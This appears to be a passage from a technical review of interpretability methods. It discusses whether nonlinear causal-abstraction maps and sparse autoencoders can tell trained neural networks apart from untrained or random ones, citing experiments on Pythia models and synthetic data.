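The proof uses the map as a lookup table. Each hidden state identifies its input, so $\phi$ can store the whole input in each coordinate. After a swap, some coordinates come from the base input and others from the source, a combination that never occurs in ordinary use. This combination determines what the algorithm would output, so the inverse map can send it to an unused hidden state that makes the network give that output. The third assumption guarantees that there are enough of these states. The map therefore computes the algorithm's answer, which the network only has to output.

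Sutter and colleagues compared linear maps with small invertible neural networks on a three-layer network trained on hierarchical equality. With linear maps, accuracy for the algorithm that computes both equalities fell substantially in the third layer. With the nonlinear map, it was nearly perfect in every layer, so the apparent location of the equalities depended on the choice of map. On an untrained network, the most complex map still exceeded 80% accuracy in the best of five runs. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because an untrained network violates the fifth assumption.

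The second task used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm has one inner variable, the order of the names. Nonlinear maps reached 100% on untrained Pythia models of every size tested, from 31 to 410 million parameters, even though only the two largest ever learned the task.

The complexity a map needed to be accurate did distinguish trained from untrained networks. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout training, while maps with one or two layers became perfect only later. The linear map came close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and its accuracy roughly followed the model's own. This resembles Zhang and Bowman's result with 1% of the labels, where a probe that could learn little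 by itself benefited most from the encoder's training. But the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model on the task, so even a linear map may learn some of the task.

### Limits of the result, and a reply

None of the maps worked for one algorithm, which copies the first item and computes the answer from it. Accuracy stayed at about 50%, although the first item seemed to be recoverable from the hidden states. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their map. They describe the theorem as proving that a map exists, through an extreme form of overfitting, without guaranteeing that it can be learned from limited data. The second and third assumptions can also fail. For example, a language model's output layer may be too narrow for some words ever to be the most probable.

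In one of the paper's experiments, the training and test sentences had no names in common, and the learned map failed on the test sentences. The 100% accuracy on untrained models therefore seems to depend on repeated names, much as accuracy on a control task depends on repeated words. Still, the maps had generalised to new sentences with familiar names, and the paper does not establish why.

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) accept the theorem but dispute its implications. They define implementation relative to a class of admissible maps, which may be as broad as one likes. Even a contrived map gives real control, since anyone who has it can make the network behave as though $p$ had changed. But they argue that a good explanation should also predict what the system will do in new circumstances, which requires stricter limits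 on the map.

Geiger and colleagues give the example of a child who can compare a pair of shapes with a pair of faces. If the child has learned the general algorithm and can tell up from down, they should also be able to compare pairs of arrows. If the child has only learned a lookup table built from shapes and faces, there is no reason to expect this. They therefore want the algorithm's variables to correspond to "vehicles native to how the system works". They cite evidence that variables located with linear maps help predict how a model handles variants of a task, such as a price comparison in another currency.

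This is a good answer to the theorem because it gives researchers a test. They can hold out whole kinds of input, as in the experiment on new names, and reject a map that fails on them. It doesn't identify the right family of maps, and Geiger and colleagues expect the right restrictions to differ between kinds of system and task. They also overstate how hard the required maps are to learn in practice when they write that even multi-layer invertible networks could not learn them. Such maps failed for the algorithm that copies the first item but were nearly perfect for the others.

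Restricting the maps does not resolve a separate problem, which is that a network can contain several mechanisms that are each sufficient for the same behaviour. Different explanations can then all be partly right. For that case, Méloux and colleagues recommend more targeted interventions instead of a smaller class of explanations.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a network's vector as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. It needs no labels. The motivation is the idea that a language model represents many more features than its vectors have dimensions, with only a few active at a time. For a vector $x$, the autoencoder computes

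$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}},$$

where $f$ sets most entries of $z$ to zero. Training brings $\hat x$ as close to $x$ as possible while keeping $z$ sparse. Each entry of $z$ is called a latent and has its own direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$.

To interpret a latent, researchers show a language model texts that activate the latent and ask for a description. They score the description by how well a language model can use it to recognise the tokens that activate the latent. High scores look like evidence that the autoencoder has found concepts the network learned.

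In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues tried the procedure on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with its weights at step 0 and with versions whose weights they redrew at random, some of which kept the trained word vectors. The scores for trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, but the random versions scored relatively low in the smallest models. Scores were near chance only in a control that gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector, which removes all information about the token.

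The examples suggest that autoencoders trained on random networks find latents for particular tokens. One latent in layer 20 responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The language model described this latent as nouns for people or entities with authority over something. Others responded to "trainers", "tasks" or "small". As with probes on untrained encoders, the random layers preserve the token's identity, so an autoencoder can recover it. If $x = Dz$ for some sparse $z$, multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$, which has the same sparse coefficients and new directions. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues also found signs that random nonlinear layers make their inputs sparser, but they leave open whether preserving sparsity or increasing it matters more.

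### Measures that separate trained from untrained networks

Heap and colleagues did find a measure that shows a difference. For each latent, they took the share $p_t$ of its activation that falls on each token $t$, and computed the entropy

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t.$$

A latent that responds only to "Stark" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight different tokens has 3 bits. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained models but tended to stay lower in random ones, because most of their latents responded to one token or a few.

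The control with fresh random vectors also had high entropy, so high entropy alone isn't evidence of learning. The trained model differed in that some of its latents had both high entropy and an accurate description. Even this combination is a rough guide to abstraction, because a latent for eight spellings of one word would have the same entropy as a latent for eight words with related meanings. Heap and colleagues call the analysis preliminary. They argue that average interpretability scores can't establish that autoencoders find anything beyond what random networks contain, but they don't rule out that autoencoders do.

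In earlier work that Heap and colleagues cite, interpretability scores were enough to distinguish trained one-layer transformers from random ones. Other researchers found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing transformers than from random ones. These results may depend on the data. In text, a single rare word often corresponds to a concept, but in chess a useful concept such as a knight fork may not correspond to anything simple in the input.

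Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained language model and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. Some of their baselines freeze the encoder or the decoder at its random starting weights and train the rest. Another trains the decoder's directions but keeps each one's cosine similarity to its random starting direction at 0.8 or above. The table gives their reported scores for these baselines and for ordinary autoencoders.

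| Measure | Fully trained autoencoder | Partly random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of latents | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Probing with a few latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Targeted edits to the model's behaviour | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These small gaps are a serious problem for the measures, but they don't show that the autoencoders learned almost nothing. A cosine limit of 0.8 is loose in the 2,304-dimensional space of one of the models tested. A direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point and still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a useful feature, whereas two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The baselines with a fixed encoder or decoder still train the other half.

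A more direct check uses artificial data with known features. Korznikov and colleagues generated vectors of 100 numbers from 3,200 features, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four kinds of autoencoder on them. When some features were much more common than others, all four autoencoders explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the features. The fourth, which allows a fixed number of active latents per vector, recovered 43%. When all the features were equally common, the fourth recovered 99.9%, while one of the others found 3 of the 3,200. Reconstruction scores would not have revealed these failures, and nobody has a list of a real language model's true features to check against.
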